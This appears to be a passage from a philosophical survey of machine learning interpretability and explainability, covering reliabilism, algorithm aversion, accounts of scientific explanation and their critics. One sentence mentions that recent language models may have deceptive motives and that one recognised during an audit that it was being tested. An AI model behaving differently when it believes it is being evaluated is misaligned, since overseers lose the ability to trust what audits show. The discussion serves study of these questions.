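- verification and validation, which check that the software computes what it should and that its results match the world;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether the results survive changes in the conditions;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- expert knowledge.

They add that transparency could be a further safeguard, though it might not be enough by itself.

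This answers part of the complaint about the Covid networks. A robustness analysis that changed the text markers could have caught the problem, and so could a radiologist who knew that shoulders have nothing to do with the virus. But the radiologist would first need to know that the network was using shoulders, so this part of the account may depend on a modest amount of interpretability.

Grote thinks the four conditions capture what is at stake but are too vague to apply. Nobody has said how accurate or robust a medical model needs to be. He also objects to Durán and Jongsma's formal definition of reliability, under which a reliable model is more likely to be correct than an unreliable one. If the old model is right 52% of the time, a new one could qualify as reliable at 54%, but a hospital would want a standard that doesn't depend on the old model's accuracy.

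Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, also caution against understanding machine learning in this way, and they consider moral justification as well as the justification of beliefs. For example, if 95% of the people a bank refuses would have defaulted, the bank has good grounds to believe that the next person it refuses would too. But no success rate can establish whether the bank is morally justified in refusing that person because of their postcode.

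### Better predictions and better care

Hatherley and colleagues accept that accuracy matters but deny that the more accurate system is always better for patients. A diagnosis helps only if a doctor acts on it, and doctors may ignore a system they don't understand. Studies of "algorithm aversion" find that people often reject an algorithm's advice even after watching it perform well for a long time. This aversion is most common among experts, among people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and when the algorithm seems opaque.

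This could reverse the ranking of two systems. Suppose a black box is right in 95 of 100 cases, but doctors follow it only 60% of the time and otherwise use their own judgement, which is right 80% of the time. If the cases in which they follow it are random, doctors and system together get 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 80 = 89 cases right. A simpler system is right in only 92 cases, but doctors follow it 90% of the time, so care is slightly better, with 0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 80 = 90.8 cases right.

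Accuracy may also matter less for some jobs. Hatherley and colleagues cite interviews by Cai and colleagues in which some pathologists wanted the AI to be as accurate as possible, while others only wanted it to point out suspicious areas for them to examine. For the second group, knowing why the system picked an area could matter more than a few points of accuracy.

The evidence that interpretability has these benefits is mixed. Doctors might follow a simple system too readily, even when it is wrong. Grote mentions research in which people struggled to spot glitches even in quite simple interpretable models, because they had too much information to take in. In 2023 he knew of no study that had tested the benefits of post-hoc explanations for medical professionals in realistic clinical settings. Hatherley and colleagues themselves report that members of two citizens' juries were less inclined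 to prioritize interpretability over accuracy in health care than in other fields.

Their argument is a reply to London, or at least to people who judge a system by its accuracy alone, but it does little to weaken Krishnan's argument. In their example, the goal is healthier patients, and interpretability is valuable because it changes what doctors do. Something else might change that too. If the hospital persuaded doctors to follow the black box 90% of the time, perhaps by showing them its record, the total would rise to 93.5 cases. A trial that measured patients' health under each system would show which one is better for them, and London and Hatherley could both accept the result.

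### Reasons without mechanisms

People rarely explain their own decisions by describing mechanisms. Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, imagines a council that votes to ban tall buildings. Residents would learn more from the two or three considerations that swayed the majority, such as the wish to protect local recreational facilities, than from scans of the members' brains at the crucial moments.

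Zerilli argues that explanations of this kind are often enough for judging whether a machine's decision is justified. If a machine takes over an official's job, people should normally expect the same kind of explanation from it as from the official. The explanation stays short because it treats the machine as if it had beliefs and goals, an approach that the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. It must also track the machine's behaviour well enough for people to predict what the machine will do with new cases. Zerilli thinks these predictions should be at least as accurate as those people can make from the reasons that human officials give.

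A program that scores prisoners who are up for parole has the goal of estimating the risk of reoffending, and one of its "beliefs" might be that prisoners over 21 whose offences rate above 8 out of 10 are high-risk. Anyone who knows this can predict that it will rate a well-behaved 18-year-old first offender with a level 7 offence as low-risk. If the program instead associated Hispanic heritage with criminality, knowing that belief would be enough for the prisoner's lawyer to challenge the score, without a description of the network's layers. Zerilli adds that the explanation lets someone who knows the standards of the field, such as fair sentencing, judge whether a decision was right, but doesn't itself make the decision right.

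This is a good account of what the borrower wants, but the two lending models show that such an explanation can easily be wrong. "The bank refuses people with irregular incomes" and "the bank refuses people from the harbour" predict every decision in the records equally well, but only one is true of each model. Zerilli can answer this because he requires explanations to predict decisions about inputs the system may not have met before, and testing the models on invented applications would expose the false explanation. His explanations therefore need to be tested with well-chosen experiments, though they don't need to describe mechanisms.

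He also assumes that the systems he discusses are too simple to have deceptive motives, so nobody needs to worry about whether they are acting in good faith. That assumption was fair for a parole program but is less safe for recent language models, at least one of which recognised during an audit that it was being tested.

In a 2026 paper, Savulescu, Babic and Cohen set a stricter standard for explanations. They think a good explanation should give the reason that actually moved someone to act, not just a reason that makes the action right. Post-hoc methods are supposed to do this, but in their view these methods provide at most reasons that would make the decision right. They still think people can trust a reliable and justifiable model without understanding it. They differ from Zerilli over what counts as an explanation, but agree that people can judge a decision without knowing the mechanism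 behind it.

### Interpretability as one set of tools

Casper gives an engineer's version of Krishnan's argument in *EIS II*, where he retells the Google case as a parable about two researchers. Alice, who is extremely skilled at mechanistic interpretability, finds neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces, develops a detailed hypothesis and supports it with five kinds of evidence. When another researcher edits the model as her hypothesis suggests, the model starts labelling many gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks at the training data, sees hardly any black people in it, and suggests adding more and retraining the model. This mostly fixes the problem without side effects.

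Casper argues that interpretability tools are "entirely fungible" with other ways of describing, evaluating and debugging a model. An engineer might learn that a model gets 85% of the data right, that a small change to an input makes it fail, or that a certain group of neurons produces a certain behaviour. All of these findings are useful if they help the engineer do something, and none should be held to a lower standard because it is more sophisticated. Casper once drafted a definition of an interpretability tool as any method that helps people predict or describe something new about a system, but later stopped caring about definitions.

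The parable illustrates the point but isn't evidence for it, since Casper decided in advance that Alice would fail. A different author could have written a version in which Bob had a balanced dataset and the model still went wrong. In the real case, according to a reader's comment, Google's remedy as of 2018 was to stop the software from labelling anything as a gorilla. That fix used neither Alice's approach nor Bob's, and it shows a risk of stating goals too narrowly, because it achieved "no more offensive labels" without making the software any better at recognising people.

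Another reader questioned whether a single standard is always fair. Early electric cars were promising but worse than petrol cars in almost every other respect, and anyone who judged them only by their performance at the time would have given up on them too soon. This is a fair defence of research on interpretability, but it does not justify a hospital buying an interpretable system today on the grounds that the technique may work in ten years.

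Krishnan and Casper recommend much the same practice but disagree about the word "interpretability". Krishnan would replace it with the names of goals, while Casper broadens it so far that even a score on a test set counts as more or less the same sort of thing. Räz's classification is somewhat closer to Casper's usage, since it includes explaining a model's behaviour by feeding it new data. The bank could therefore call its invented applications a substitute for interpretability or an example of it, depending on whose vocabulary it adopts, and it would learn the same thing from them either way.

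### Whether people could do without it altogether

Even if every current use of interpretability has a good replacement, as Krishnan argues, people may still need interpretability. Beisbart and Räz call her conclusion "too quick", partly because interpretability may be a useful all-purpose means, as money is. A person could barter for any one item in a shop, but arranging a separate swap for every item would take too much time.

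Interpretability could be worth buying even if a special test could replace it in each use. Suppose a bank has ten questions about a model and can answer each with a separate test costing £10,000. For £40,000, it can instead study the model's workings and answer eight of the ten. A test is cheaper for any single question, but testing for all ten costs £100,000, while the study and the two remaining tests cost £60,000.

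It is an open question whether interpretability resembles money, which is useful to almost anyone who has it. An engineer's understanding of a network is of little use to a patient until someone turns it into something the patient can use. Beisbart and Räz say only that interpretability may be an all-purpose means, and they ask philosophers to work out more precisely which goals it serves. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* takes a more hopeful view. It objects to a "divide-and-conquer strategy" in which researchers find a separate method for each context, and proposes that they study the structure a system acquires in training.

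Beisbart and Räz also suggest that interpretability may be valuable in itself, since understanding is often thought to be one of the ultimate aims of science. A physicist who wants to understand nature can't replace that goal with an error rate. But understanding nature is different from understanding a model. Beisbart and Räz discuss Sullivan's argument that scientists can learn about melanoma, a skin cancer, from a network they don't understand well, provided they have good evidence of how the network relates to the disease. If she is right, even science needs interpretable models less than it seems to.

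The most serious difficulty for Krishnan is that people can't always say what their goals are. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) gives this as the reason for wanting explanations. It accepts that many systems don't need them, including software that sorts mail by postal code and software that prevents aircraft from colliding. Explanations become useful when the statement of the problem is incomplete. For example, nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, and a lender may want to be fair without being able to express its whole idea of fairness as a formula. This incompleteness differs from uncertainty that engineers can calculate, such as the uncertainty in an estimate of a missile's position.

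In the lending example, the bank measured wrongful refusals because it already suspected that they might differ between groups. If the model had been refusing recently widowed people, the table would not have shown it, and the bank might not have thought to draw up another. A person reading the model's main rules could recognise this as wrong even if they had never written down that lenders shouldn't do it. Krishnan's "where possible" allows for such cases, but she doesn't show how many there are, which matters a great deal.

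Recent arguments about advanced AI depend largely on problems that nobody has listed. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that interpretability must mature quickly if it is to matter. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts, compares doubters to epidemiologists who say they can do without genetics, and claims that deep causal theories always lead to transformative products. The history of mastectomy shows that "always" is too strong, but London's examples don't refute the general idea. Doctors used aspirin successfully without knowing its mechanism, but knowing it could still help chemists design a better drug.

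*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published in AI Frontiers, points out that few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by measuring what every neuron contributes. It argues that AI models are also complex systems whose behaviour emerges from huge numbers of weak connections, so explaining the parts may never explain the whole. Krishnan's objection is different. She thinks that people can often get what they want without interpretability, whereas the article doubts that they can get this kind of interpretability at all.

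## The reply that neural networks are explainable like other objects of science

Krishnan and Lipton doubt that "interpretability" has a clear meaning, and Krishnan also doubts that people always need it. Erasmus and colleagues instead start from the worry that the best neural networks have become too complex for anyone to explain. Many people think developers must give up explainability to gain accuracy, because hard problems need complex networks. Many also think people need an explanation of a system to judge whether to trust it. Together, these views imply that the more accurate a diagnostic program is, the less anyone can tell whether it deserves trust, even though accuracy should count in its favour.

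Erasmus and colleagues avoid this result by denying that complexity makes a network unexplainable. Their "indefeasibility thesis" is that adding complexity to the explanation of a phenomenon doesn't make the phenomenon any less explainable. They accept that extra detail can make an explanation harder to understand, or even bad, but they argue that it is still an explanation.

### Four accounts of explanation

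The thesis relies on four accounts of explanation that philosophers of science have developed since the 1940s. Each specifies what must connect an explanation to what it explains.

In a *deductive-nomological* explanation, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim described in 1948, the connection is a deductive argument with true premises, at least one of which is a law of nature or something like it. For example, the steel bearing's movement when someone brings a magnet near follows from a simple law about magnets. A physicist could replace that law with detailed laws of force and motion, and add the magnet's distance and the friction of the table. If the detailed laws together entail the simple one, the bearing's movement still follows.

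Hempel later added *inductive-statistical* explanation, for events that the premises only make probable. A mutation in the BRCA1 gene raises the probability of breast cancer, so a statistical law about the mutation, together with the fact that a patient has it, explains her cancer. Further facts about the patient may raise or lower the probability. Erasmus and colleagues say that these facts change how successful the explanation is but not what kind of inference it is. The thesis is less secure here, because they also say that information that lowers the probability of cancer can't explain why someone has it, so an extra fact could defeat an explanation. A defender would have to answer that the fact defeats the explanation because of its content, and that added complexity alone would not.

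A *causal-mechanical* explanation, in the account Wesley Salmon proposed in 1984, shows how an event fits into the causal structure of the world. A sound wave is a causal process because it carries its structure continuously through space and time. Two such processes interact when they meet and change each other. Noise-cancelling headphones use this kind of interaction to cancel a sound wave with an inverted copy of it.

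According to the *new mechanist* account, which goes back largely to a 2000 paper by Machamer, Darden and Craver, explaining a phenomenon means describing the entities and activities that regularly bring it about, with no gaps between start and finish. To explain how a cell makes a protein, a biologist describes how messenger RNA binds to a ribosome, what the ribosome and other molecules then do, and how the finished protein comes free. A process that involves more molecules is just a more complicated mechanism.

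Some accounts define explanation in terms of deductions, causal processes or mechanisms. None of these has a maximum length, so anyone who accepts such an account will find it hard to say at what size a network becomes unexplainable.

### The breast-density network

The main example is the network that grades the density of breast tissue. Dense tissue raises a woman's risk of cancer and makes tumours harder to see on a mammogram, but radiologists judge density by eye and often disagree. Constance Lehman of Massachusetts General Hospital, Regina Barzilay of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and their colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard design for recognising images. Its first 17 layers pick out patterns by sliding small filters across the picture, and the last layer combines the results. *Mammographic breast density assessment using deep learning* reports that the team trained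 the network on 41,479 mammograms from 27,684 women, using radiologists' original grades, and tested it on 8,677 others. According to Erasmus and colleagues, it matched the expert grade for 77% of the test images, and for 87% when choosing only between dense and non-dense. In clinical use at the hospital, the figures rose to 90% and 94%.

A deductive-nomological explanation covers one grade at a time. It deduces the grade from premises that state every weight and connection in the network, the brightness of every point in one woman's mammogram, and the rule that the program picks the most probable category.

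In a causal-mechanical explanation, the causal processes are the image entering the network and the operations of each layer, and the interactions are the signals between neurons. A new mechanist would call the neurons and layers entities and their signalling an activity. The mechanism starts with an image and a network in a certain configuration, and ends with a classification. The description could go down to the computer's circuits, but mechanists usually stop at a level that their field takes for granted. Erasmus and colleagues stop at the neurons because they see no sign that the classification depends on anything lower.

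They use inductive-statistical explanation to answer a different question, why the network's grades are usually accurate. Details of the training procedure serve as the statistical laws, and facts about the training images as the particular circumstances. If these together make accurate grades probable, they explain the accuracy.

This is the weakest of the four applications. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, objects that Hempel wanted to explain individual events, and that it is unclear how details of training could become statistical laws. Also, in 2024 nobody had a satisfactory explanation of why deep networks often do well on new examples. Räz points out that many of them have so many adjustable numbers (parameters), compared with the size of their training sets, that one would expect them to fit the training examples closely and do badly on new ones. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters,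 which is over 250 for each mammogram in the training set. The test on new mammograms is good evidence that the network works on them, but it doesn't explain why.

The agreement rates also depend on more than the network and its training. *Artificial intelligence in mammographic phenotyping of breast cancer risk* gives three scores for the same network, on a scale that corrects for chance and where 1 is perfect agreement: 0.67 against the original grades, 0.78 against the consensus of five radiologists on 500 mammograms, and 0.85 in the clinic. In the clinic, radiologists saw the network's assessment before accepting or rejecting it, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *Artificial Intelligence Used in Clinical Practice to Measure Breast Density*. They accepted it for 10,149 of 10,763 mammograms, which is where the 94% comes from.

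Seeing the network's answer probably made agreement more likely. *Impact of a Deep Learning Model for Predicting Mammographic Breast Density* (Dontchos, Cavallo-Hom and colleagues, 2022) compared 85,124 mammograms from before and after two sites adopted a network to predict breast density. The odds of a "dense" rating fell by 7% at one site and 19% at the other, while they rose by 13% at a third site that never used the network. A statistical explanation of the 94% would therefore have to include the radiologists as well as the network's training.

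### A network worked by hand

A network small enough to calculate on paper makes it easier to see what the deductive explanation contains. This one has two inputs, *x*1 and *x*2, and two hidden neurons between the inputs and the output. One hidden neuron subtracts *x*2 from *x*1, the other subtracts *x*1 from *x*2, and both replace a negative result with zero. The output is their sum. If *x*1 is 2 and *x*2 is 1, the calculation runs as follows, where "max" means the larger of two numbers:

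- first hidden neuron: max(0, 2 − 1) = 1
- second hidden neuron: max(0, 1 − 2) = 0
- output: 1 + 0 = 1

Someone who asks why the output was 1 can have a complete answer. The network has six weights (1 and −1 into the first hidden neuron, −1 and 1 into the second, and 1 from each to the output). True statements of those weights, the rules for the neurons and the two inputs together entail the output.

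A longer version of the same deduction exists for a network with billions of weights, because each neuron still only multiplies, adds and applies its rule. A ResNet-18 needs about 1.8 billion multiplications for a picture of the usual size, which would take a person 57 years at one per second without sleeping.

Erasmus and colleagues call both deductions explanations because both satisfy the same definition. They have a point, since it would be arbitrary to accept a deduction with six weights and reject one with six billion. Similarly, the four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring countries match, and mathematicians accept its proof even though it relies on a computer for more steps than anyone could check by hand. However, the main purpose of a proof is to establish that the theorem is true, whereas someone who asks why a network gave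 an output already knows that it did.

Few people would be satisfied with the list of weights, even for the small network, because there is a much better answer. The network calculates the distance between two numbers, and 2 and 1 are 1 apart. Anyone who knows this can tell immediately that inputs of 7 and 3 will give 4. Someone who has only the list must redo the calculation, unless they spot the pattern. Most people would spot it with six weights, but they could not with 11 million, and a network that grades mammograms may not have a pattern that simple.

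The list also contains too much. The second hidden neuron produced 0, so the output would have been 1 whatever the weight connecting that neuron to it. In a famous philosophical example of the same problem, a magician casts a spell on some salt, which then dissolves in water. All hexed salt dissolves in water (because all salt does), so the conclusion follows from true premises, but the spell had nothing to do with it. Erasmus and colleagues reply that irrelevant premises make an explanation worse but don't stop it from being an explanation, and that the complexity of accurate networks isn't irrelevant in this way. The second claim is plausible for all the outputs taken together, but many weights may be irrelevant to a single output.

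Deduction can even run in the wrong direction. If the output was 1, *x*2 was 1 and *x*1 was the larger input, it follows that *x*1 was 2, but the output doesn't explain the input. Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge that James Woodward's account of explanation may handle such problems better. According to Woodward, an explanation shows how the outcome would have been different if its causes had been different. They don't adopt his account because it also requires explanations to be deeper or more satisfying, and they don't think depth or satisfaction should affect whether a phenomenon is explainable.

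They may not have needed to distance themselves from Woodward's account. With the list of weights, we can work out what would have happened with any other input. If *x*2 had been 4, the hidden neurons would have produced 0 and 2, and the output would have been 2. A computer can do the same for a network with billions of weights, so complexity doesn't seem to undermine the core of Woodward's account either.

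### Whether networks have laws and causes

Páez argues that the thesis is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" means whatever produced the output, whether or not anybody can describe it. Erasmus and colleagues agree that this meaning would not help people who want AI explained, and say they mean explanations that scientists can give. In that case, Páez thinks the thesis is false, because nobody can give a true description of what produced a deep network's output.

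His main reason is that nobody can verify the weights in the hidden layers, since many different settings of the weights would predict equally well. In the small network, for example, doubling the four weights that lead into the hidden neurons and halving the two that lead out of them would leave every output the same. A person who saw only inputs and outputs couldn't tell the two versions apart, but a person who had the file could read the weights. In *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook list the learned weights among the things that researchers know exhaustively about an AI system, in contrast to a brain. Páez is right about a patient whose hospital uses a secret model, but the obstacle there is secrecy, which would be just as great if the model had only six weights.

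Páez has a better objection about laws. Hempel insisted that a law must be general, not just a summary of particular facts, and a trained network's weights are particular facts about one object. A defender could treat the weights as circumstances, like the position of the magnet, and treat the general rule that a neuron's output follows from its inputs and weights as the law. This rule is general enough, but it is only arithmetic plus the assumption that the computer works properly, and many philosophers would hesitate to call that a law of nature. Páez also isn't entirely consistent. He writes that there is nothing general in a trained model, but earlier in the same chapter he compares models to laws of nature because they cover infinitely many inputs.

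The comparison with laws also leads Páez to object that all four accounts explain particular events, such as one grade for one mammogram, and not the model as a whole. Hempel and Oppenheim admitted in 1948 that they had no solution to the problem of explaining laws, and Páez thinks the situation is no better today.

Páez also denies that networks have causes or mechanisms in the required sense. He argues that a network is mathematical, unlike sound waves, which are physical, and that talk of neurons sending "signals" is an analogy. The computer running the network does contain causal processes, but he sees no way to match them with the operations in the hidden layers. Salmon's account probably does fit networks badly. But changing a weight in the computer's memory changes what the computer does next, so the weight is a cause in Woodward's sense. Páez agrees that a theory of this type would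 suit networks better.

None of these objections depends on a network's complexity. They apply to the network with six weights as much as to a ResNet-18, so if they succeeded, the small network would be unexplainable too, which is hard to believe when its behaviour can be explained in one sentence. Páez gives Erasmus and colleagues good reason to choose different accounts of explanation, but he doesn't show that a network becomes less explainable as it grows.

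### The unificationist objection

Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, accepts the thesis for all four accounts but argues that it fails on a fifth. On the *unificationist* account, developed by Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher, scientists explain by deriving many kinds of fact from a few patterns of argument. Derivations from Newton's laws, for example, follow the same pattern for planets, cannonballs and tides, with only the masses, positions and speeds changing. A good pattern must also restrict what can go into it, because otherwise any valid form of argument would appear to unify everything.

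Complexity matters on this account, since a theory that needs more patterns of premise unifies less. Prasetya grants that the breast-density network is strict, because it accepts only numbers that represent the points of an image. But explaining it requires a premise for every weight, and all those premises yield conclusions only about breast tissue. Prasetya concludes that networks aren't explainable in the unificationist sense, and that people should ask in what sense AI systems are explainable rather than whether they are.

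Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, welcome the new question but defend the thesis. They argue that a derivation which unifies little is still an explanation, only a less impressive one. A committed unificationist would probably reject this. Kitcher counted a derivation as an explanation only if it belongs to the set that best unifies our beliefs, and he used this condition to exclude cases like the hexed salt. If every less unifying derivation counted as an explanation, the hexed salt derivation would count too.

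Their other reply is that unification is a property of theories, so nobody should look for it in the explanation of a single network. Researchers train and analyse many networks with the same methods, and the ResNet-18 design can sort everyday pictures into over 1,000 categories as well as grade mammograms. This suggests counting premises differently. Astronomers who apply Newton's laws to a newly discovered solar system don't count each planet's mass as an extra law. If weights are like masses, one short pattern (multiply, add, apply the rule and repeat) covers every network.

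But this pattern may not be strict enough. Networks can approximate any continuous function, and the pattern fits a network with random weights as well as a trained one. It explains why each network gives its output, but not why the trained network's outputs usually match radiologists' judgments.

In *Head-to-head comparisons of breast density assessment models using deep learning*, Anant, Hernández López and colleagues (2026) trained networks of three designs on the same digital mammograms. Each matched the radiologists' four-way grade for 70% to 73% of new images. Since the designs have different layers and connections, the complete deductions for one mammogram would differ almost entirely, even where all three networks gave the same grade. You couldn't tell from a list of weights what the networks had in common, so Prasetya's demand for a unifying explanation seems reasonable if the aim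 is to find that out.

### Explanations that nobody can follow

Bas van Fraassen, Peter Achinstein and others defend pragmatic accounts, on which an explanation must suit the person who asks for it. A calculation that takes 57 years suits nobody, so on these accounts it may not be an explanation.

Erasmus and colleagues reply that people can choose whichever account of explanation suits their purpose, without making suitability part of the definition of explanation. They also point out that most recent philosophical accounts of understanding require a person to have an explanation of the phenomenon and to meet a further condition, such as grasping the explanation, that depends partly on the person. These accounts leave room for someone to explain what they don't understand. Students, for example, often write out a correct derivation before they see the point of it.

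Räz disagrees. In principle, one could answer a question about an output by citing the entire model, its training data and the whole training process, but he denies that this would be an explanation, because it is too large for anyone to grasp. He holds that explanations must rest on facts and be graspable, at least in principle and after suitable training. These requirements are in tension, since people usually make facts graspable by leaving some out or distorting them. He leaves the judgment of whether a scientific explanation is graspable to the scientific community rather than to each individual, though the community's members may disagree or be wrong.

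The two sides agree that the complete calculation exists and that nobody can follow it, so they are partly arguing about what the word "explanation" means. But the definition would matter if a law gave borrowers a right to an explanation. Handing over a file of weights wouldn't meet Räz's definition, but it would meet the one Erasmus and colleagues prefer, so a bank could comply that way. Erasmus and colleagues can avoid this outcome only by advising lawmakers to ask for something else. In effect they do, because they think many calls for explainability should be about whether people can understand the explanations that already exist.

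### Understanding as success in use

Páez would rather drop "explanation" from the debate and speak of "understandable AI". He treats understanding as an ability to use what one knows, and borrows an example from the philosopher Henk de Regt to show that knowing a cause isn't enough. A student may correctly say that carbon dioxide causes global warming without understanding why, because she doesn't know about the greenhouse effect. Someone who understands an AI system can say what it would do in other circumstances, and may also be able to fix, improve or game it.

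Other people can test these abilities and may find that a supposed explanation doesn't help. Páez cites an experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues in which saliency maps gave people very little help in predicting how a network would classify new images. In another experiment, van der Waa and colleagues tested whether people could identify the factor behind a system's advice and predict its advice in new situations. Compared with no explanation, showing people what would have changed the advice helped with neither task. Showing them rules helped them identify the factor but not predict new advice. Such tests are less common than they should be. Páez reports that only 36 of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed an output, included a user study.

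Páez favours surrogate models, such as short decision trees that imitate a network. He admits that they aren't strictly true of the network but considers them "true enough" for particular purposes. The evidence for them is weaker than his evidence against the alternatives. A surrogate can be a set of rules, and by his own standard the rules in van der Waa's experiment passed one test of understanding and failed another. He also praises a short list of rules for predicting strokes, which Letham and colleagues derived from patient data. The list predicted strokes about as well as some more complicated models, which is a good reason for a hospital to use it instead of them, but this doesn't show that the list helped anyone understand a neural network.

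Whether an explanation succeeds also depends on what it is used for. Someone who mistook the bank's income model for the postcode model could still predict the next refusal under the same conditions, but would give an applicant bad advice.

### Explaining the parts and explaining the whole

Kästner and Crook object to explaining AI systems one context at a time. They want researchers to study a trained system as biologists study an organism, by finding out which parts matter and how they work together. One reason is that the European Union's AI Act requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to understand those systems' capacities and limitations, and they argue that explanations of single outputs aren't enough for this.

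Kästner and Crook's example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A saliency map could mark the label as important, but wouldn't explain why the model relied on it rather than the fruit. Researchers who studied CLIP's internals found neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to text about it. Knowing this, people could predict that other labels would fool the model too. They say that ordinary reliability testing wouldn't have revealed the problem, and they ask readers to imagine the same weakness in an airport's weapons scanner.

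Kästner and Crook's criticism also applies to the deductive explanation, though they aren't replying to Erasmus and colleagues. That explanation includes every weight in the network but covers only one output. One long calculation ends in "phone" for the apple, and another would end in "piano" for a banana with a different label. Nobody could tell from the two lists of premises that the model had made the same kind of mistake twice. Erasmus and colleagues allow for higher-level explanations of what particular neurons or layers do, and they rightly say that these don't cancel the lower-level ones. But besides making the same facts easier to follow, a higher-level explanation can show that two outputs have something in common.

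The best evidence that such explanations are possible comes from a study by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues of an image classifier called InceptionV1. They found neurons that seemed to detect curves, traced their connections back through the early layers, and concluded that the network assembles curves from lines. To rule out the possibility that the neurons were only detecting a few familiar curved objects, the researchers tested them on artificial curves, and the neurons responded whatever the colour or filling. One of the researchers then built a curve detector by hand-setting its weights according to their account, and its responses were very similar to the original's.

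This is strong evidence of a mechanism, and it counts against Páez's claim that networks don't have any. It also supports the hope that complexity can be manageable, since the curve detector has over 50,000 parameters but can be described in a few sentences. Still, the detector is only one part of the network, and someone could know how InceptionV1 detects a curve without knowing how it classifies a picture. Kästner and Crook respond to a similar worry about models with billions of parameters. They say that patterns recur within a network and that researchers needn't explain everything to gain important benefits. That is reasonable, but it makes explaining the whole system an ideal to work towards, while the benefits so far come from explaining parts.

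### What remains of Krishnan's objection

Erasmus and colleagues are right that complexity alone doesn't make networks unexplainable, at least in the deductive sense of explanation. This matters because understanding requires an explanation.

But the thesis doesn't refute Krishnan. She objected that an account of the causal process inside a network doesn't show whether there was a good reason for the result. The deductive explanation of a mammogram's grade is such an account. A radiologist could read a complete and true explanation of this kind and still not know whether the grade was correct. The thesis also doesn't affect her claim about other means, since a bank can count how many creditworthy people it refuses whether or not its model is explainable.

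The thesis moves the difficulty from explanation to understanding. Erasmus and colleagues say that if trust requires only explainability, there is no cause for worry, because accurate networks are as explainable as simple ones. But a doctor can't judge a program by an explanation that takes 57 years to follow. If trust requires an explanation that the doctor can understand, the odd result about accuracy returns, because the most accurate networks are often the hardest to understand. Erasmus and colleagues largely accept this, writing that "the problem has always been understanding the explanations that were available". They define interpretation as turning an explanation into a more understandable one, but the definition doesn't specify who has to understand it or what they need to do with it.

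## Interpretability defined relative to a person and a task

Erasmus and colleagues call a network interpretable if someone can turn a hard explanation of it, such as the 57-year calculation, into an easier one. They take talk of interpreting a network or dataset to mean interpreting an explanation that involves it.

### How one explanation replaces another

A *partial* interpretation still explains the same thing as the original explanation. A doctor who can't follow why the breast-density network graded a mammogram as dense might receive simpler premises that lead to the same grade. A partial interpretation can also keep the premises and conclusion but change the reasoning between them, as when a mathematician finds a shorter proof.

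In a *total* interpretation, every part changes, including the thing to be explained. Suppose an explanation of the network uses a variable *v*. Someone learns from how the system was set up that *v* stands for tissue that looks white on an X-ray, and rewrites the explanation accordingly. The old version explained why *v* matters to the grade, and the new one explains why white tissue does.

Erasmus and colleagues argue that an explanation of one thing helps someone understand another only if the two are suitably related. For example, an explanation in terms of dense tissue can replace one in terms of white tissue if there is some justification for the swap. But tumours also look white on a mammogram, so this swap could mislead a radiologist in some of the cases that matter most.

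*Local* and *global* interpretations differ in how much they explain. One explanation is local relative to another if it covers only some of the same cases. The small network worked by hand earlier, which calculates the distance between two numbers, shows how a local explanation can help. If *x*1 is greater than *x*2, then *x*2 − *x*1 is negative, so the second hidden neuron always passes on zero. The first passes on *x*1 − *x*2 unchanged, and this becomes the output. Three of the six weights no longer matter, and anyone can work out the output for inputs of 7 and 3 with one subtraction, which gives 4. But for inputs of 3 and 7, the rule gives −4, while the network still gives 4. A local explanation is therefore safe only if its user knows which cases it covers.

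Two widely used tools, LIME and SHAP, do something similar with large networks. They measure how far other inputs are from the one in question and build a simple model that imitates the network near that input. Their users rarely get a boundary as clear as *x*1 > *x*2.

#### Approximation and the growing tree

LIME's simple models are also *approximative*, because they only roughly match the network. If *f* is the function that the network computes and *g* is an easier one, a common measure of the mismatch is the squared error, added up over all the inputs:

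∫ (*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² d*x*

Squaring stops positive and negative errors from cancelling out, and it makes one large error count for more than several small ones.

Erasmus and colleagues say that linear models are often too inflexible to approximate a whole network, and the small network is an extreme case. If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the best linear approximation always outputs 1/3. Raising *x*1 increases the network's output when *x*1 is the larger input and reduces it when *x*1 is the smaller, so these effects average to zero and the approximation gives *x*1 a weight of zero. The mean squared error is only 1/18, but a reader would conclude that the inputs make no difference.

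Decision trees are more flexible. To *distil* a network into a tree, a developer generates inputs, records the network's outputs and trains a tree on the pairs. Because the network can label any number of inputs, the tree can become as accurate as the developer wants if it can keep growing. In practice, useful networks tend to produce very large trees, and limiting a tree's size makes it match the network less well.

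The small network again shows the trade-off. Suppose a tree divides each input into equal bands and gives one answer for each combination of bands. The typical error below is the square root of the average squared error.

| Bands per input | Endpoints of the tree | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 64 | 0.05 |
| 32 | 1,024 | 0.013 |

Halving the error takes about four times as many endpoints. With ten inputs, eight bands each would already require over a billion.

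Erasmus and colleagues argue that as the tree becomes more accurate, the understanding gained by approximating disappears. The only advantage left is that people may be more familiar with trees than with networks. By then the interpretation is close to *isomorphic*, meaning that the second explanation has the same structure as the first in a different form. An isomorphic interpretation can be short. The phrase "the distance between the two numbers" gives every output of the small network exactly, so the trade-off in the table comes from requiring the interpretation to be a tree. For a large network, such a phrase may not exist, or nobody may know it.

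### Easier for whom

Erasmus and colleagues show that two equivalent explanations can differ in how easy they are to understand, just as a person can understand an English sentence but be unable to read an exact translation of it. The difference must then depend partly on the reader. In a user study, *XALIGN* (2026), people tried a display that linked scores for each feature of the data to a set of rules. Those trained in explanation methods connected the scores to the rules fairly readily, but an expert in meteorological data found the link less intuitive. By Erasmus and colleagues' definition, the same display was a better interpretation for some users than for others.

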